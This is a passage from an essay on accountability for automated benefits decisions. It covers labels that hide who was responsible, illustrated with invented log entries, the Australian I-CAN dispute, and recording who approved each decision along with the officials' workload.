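A benefits office could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a caseworker's screen shows "income verified" as soon as the software sends a query to the bank, before any reply arrives. She relies on it and signs a wrong denial. Her name is on the letter, and an investigator who looks no further will recommend more training for her. With a copy of the screen as she saw it, the investigator would trace the error to whoever designed the message.

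Celantano was in a similar position, although he could have prevented the problem by reading one letter. He said there were "hundreds of template letters around". Kerr noted the lack of evidence about which templates Celantano had used or what they contained. The court examined Celantano's thoughts in detail, but whoever wrote the misleading sentence never had to explain it.

### Labels that hide who was responsible

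An agency can also shift responsibility, sometimes unintentionally, by misdescribing what happened. The table gives four examples, each with an invented log entry that would expose the mistake.

| Label | What happened | Who avoids answering | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Application incomplete" | The software rejected a complete application because of a deposit | The agency, which reports no denial | All required documents received 3 March. Bank check failed 5 March. Claim closed as incomplete. No document requested. |
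| "Technical update" | The agency halved the size of gift that the software ignores | The manager who wanted to spend less | Gift limit changed from R1,000 to R500 at the finance director's request. Test on last year's files: 3,100 more denials. |
| "Decided by an officer" | An official signed a draft that she could not change | Whoever withheld the power to change it | Draft opened 10:04:10, signed 10:04:19. Applicant's letter not opened. "Approve claim" button disabled for this user. |
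| "You had a right of appeal" | The appeal repeated the original check | The agency and the reviewing body | New evidence not accepted. Same bank data, same rule, same result. Reviewer has no power to replace the decision. |

An auditor can test the "incomplete" label across a whole programme by counting the files that the agency closed as incomplete even though they contained every required document. If there are 2,000, the agency has left 2,000 denials out of its published figures and owes 2,000 people a decision they can appeal.

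A change described as "technical" is harder to expose, and American agencies have a legal reason to prefer that description. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that agencies can change internal guidance without going through a lengthy public procedure or publishing any documentation, and that it is unclear when an algorithm that binds officials stops being guidance and becomes a rule. Talbert, whose examples include the eCAT disability tool, wants agencies to disclose which options a program blocks, the order in which it takes officials through a case and which parts of the program shape the official record. He does not ask for source code, which is sensible because a claimant's lawyer can learn more from being told in one sentence that the gift limit has halved than from reading thousands of lines of code. But agencies should also disclose who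 asked for the change.

Australia's disability scheme has prompted a dispute about the third label. The government planned to generate support plans with a tool called I-CAN, after an interview by a staff member. The agency's spokesperson said it was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would do the assessments. Brennan and colleagues replied that a human makes a process less automated only if that human has real power over the outcome. Under the plan, assessors could not change the result, only request a new assessment with different inputs. If that description is right, the assessor should answer for the accuracy of the interview, and the people who designed the tool and approved its use should answer for the amount of support.

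The label "review after the fact" can be accurate but misleading when the reviewer can't change the result. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some automated Australian decisions, even at the independent tribunal, can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. This may be enough to correct a mistyped answer, but if the first result came from a bad rule, the second will be the same, and the agency can cite the completed review in its defence.

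These logs are useful only if the system records events as they happen and nobody can alter the entries later. The agency must also hold its own copy, because a contractor with the only copy would control the evidence about its own work.

### A name for every approval

One proposal is to record the name of the person who accepts each result a system proposes. Blycha and colleagues similarly suggest registering AI agents and linking each one to at least one identified legal person.

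When officials sign their decisions, an agency can trace carelessness to a person. Suppose four officials sign denials drafted by software, and an auditor rechecks 100 from each and finds 4, 5, 6 and 33 wrong ones. The agency knows to examine the work of the official with 33 first. Without the signatures, it would know only that 12 per cent of the rechecked denials were wrong, and might send all four officials for training or blame the software.

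But the fourth official may not be careless. If she had one minute for each file and the others had ten, the most likely cause is her workload, which a manager set. If the entry contains only her name, she becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the agency's staffing. The entry should also include how long she had, how many files were waiting and who set the target. She should be able to return a file marked "not enough time" without a penalty. If she returns 60 files in a week, her manager has to explain why she didn't have enough time.

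Fear of blame could also make officials worse at their jobs. An official who expects trouble over any mistaken payment may ask for another document in every case, which would make applicants wait longer. The effect would be stronger if the agency recorded who approved each payment but not who denied each claim, because denying a claim would then be the safe choice. The agency should record who made each decision and check both payments and denials for mistakes.

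Applicants need an office that must reply to them, and an auditor or a court must be able to see who signed the decision. Applicants don't necessarily need the official's name, and disclosing it could expose staff to harassment. If the public record lists only a job title, as Australian statutes do, the agency must also record who held that job on the day of the decision.

The case for recording names is stronger for the people who approve rules than for the officials who sign individual files. An official who signs ten files a day affects about 2,200 people in a working year and may have only minutes for each. Whoever approves the gift limit affects everyone who applies and usually has weeks to consider it. An agency that wants to record names should begin with the people who approve its rules, limits and default outcomes.
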